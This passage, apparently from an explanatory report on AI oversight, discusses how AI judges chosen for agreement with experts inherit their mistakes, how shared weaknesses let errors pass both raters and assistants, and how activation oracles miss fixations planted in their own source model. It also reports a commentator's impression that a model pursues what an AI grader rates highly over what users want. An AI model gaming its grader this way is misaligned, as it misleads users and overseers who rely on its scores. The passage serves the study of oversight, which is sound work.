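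Baig and colleagues use expert preferences because much of AI safety research has no clear measure of success. For example, it may be years before research on future risks has a result to check. In such cases, a developer can't tell whether a model that disagrees with the experts has worse or better judgement than they do.

### What raters and their assistants both miss

Choosing an AI judge because it agrees with people can preserve their mistakes. Suppose 100 answers each contain an error that a reader would find only by looking it up, and experts approve 90 of them. A judge that makes the same decisions will agree with the experts on all 100 answers, while a judge that finds every error and rejects all 100 will agree with them on only ten. A developer selecting for agreement would choose the first judge, even though it approves 90 answers that contain errors.

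*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) found a milder sign of the same dependence. Two AI judges labelled how models responded when users disagreed with them, and each matched human labels about 82% of the time. Both did worst at labelling what happened to the disputed claim, where human annotators also agreed least. Because people struggled to answer that question consistently, agreement with their labels couldn't show that a judge was reliable on it.

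An assistant can catch errors that people miss, but only if its weaknesses differ from theirs. Suppose a rater alone catches 50% of errors and the assistant alone catches 60%. If they miss errors independently, together they will catch 80%. If the assistant catches everything the rater does, together they will catch only 60%. Training can make this worse, because the policy gains reward from errors that both of them miss.

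Models built from the same starting point may share weaknesses. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, which might reveal things that the other model's answers don't. In August 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues trained oracles on two models that had been given fixations, one on Italian food and the other on military submarines. According to MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), each oracle was worse at detecting the fixation of the model it came from, but detected the other model's fixation. The researchers found the same pattern in 20 models with secret words. These quirks were planted and didn't arise from ordinary training, but the results are a reason for caution about using a copy of a model to check the original.

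Using a critic from another company should help, though perhaps less as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, and that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Pan and colleagues found gaps shared by every model they tested. On 206 of 1,094 questions, none of 32 model configurations gave every answer that sources supported. One question was how many votes a New Zealand marriage bill had received at its first reading, for which reports gave both 78 and 80. However, the models had to answer from memory, and a critic that could search the web would have a better chance of finding the missing figure.

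A model can also learn to score well with the judge instead of serving the user. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement, but it is what one would expect if developers train a model against AI judges for long enough.

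Developers can test an assistant without relying on raters' opinions by planting errors in answers, as OpenAI's contractors did for CriticGPT. They can then count how many of those errors raters catch with and without help, and how many good answers raters wrongly reject. The test covers only the kinds of errors people think to plant, so developers also need to investigate failures found after release and add them to the test.
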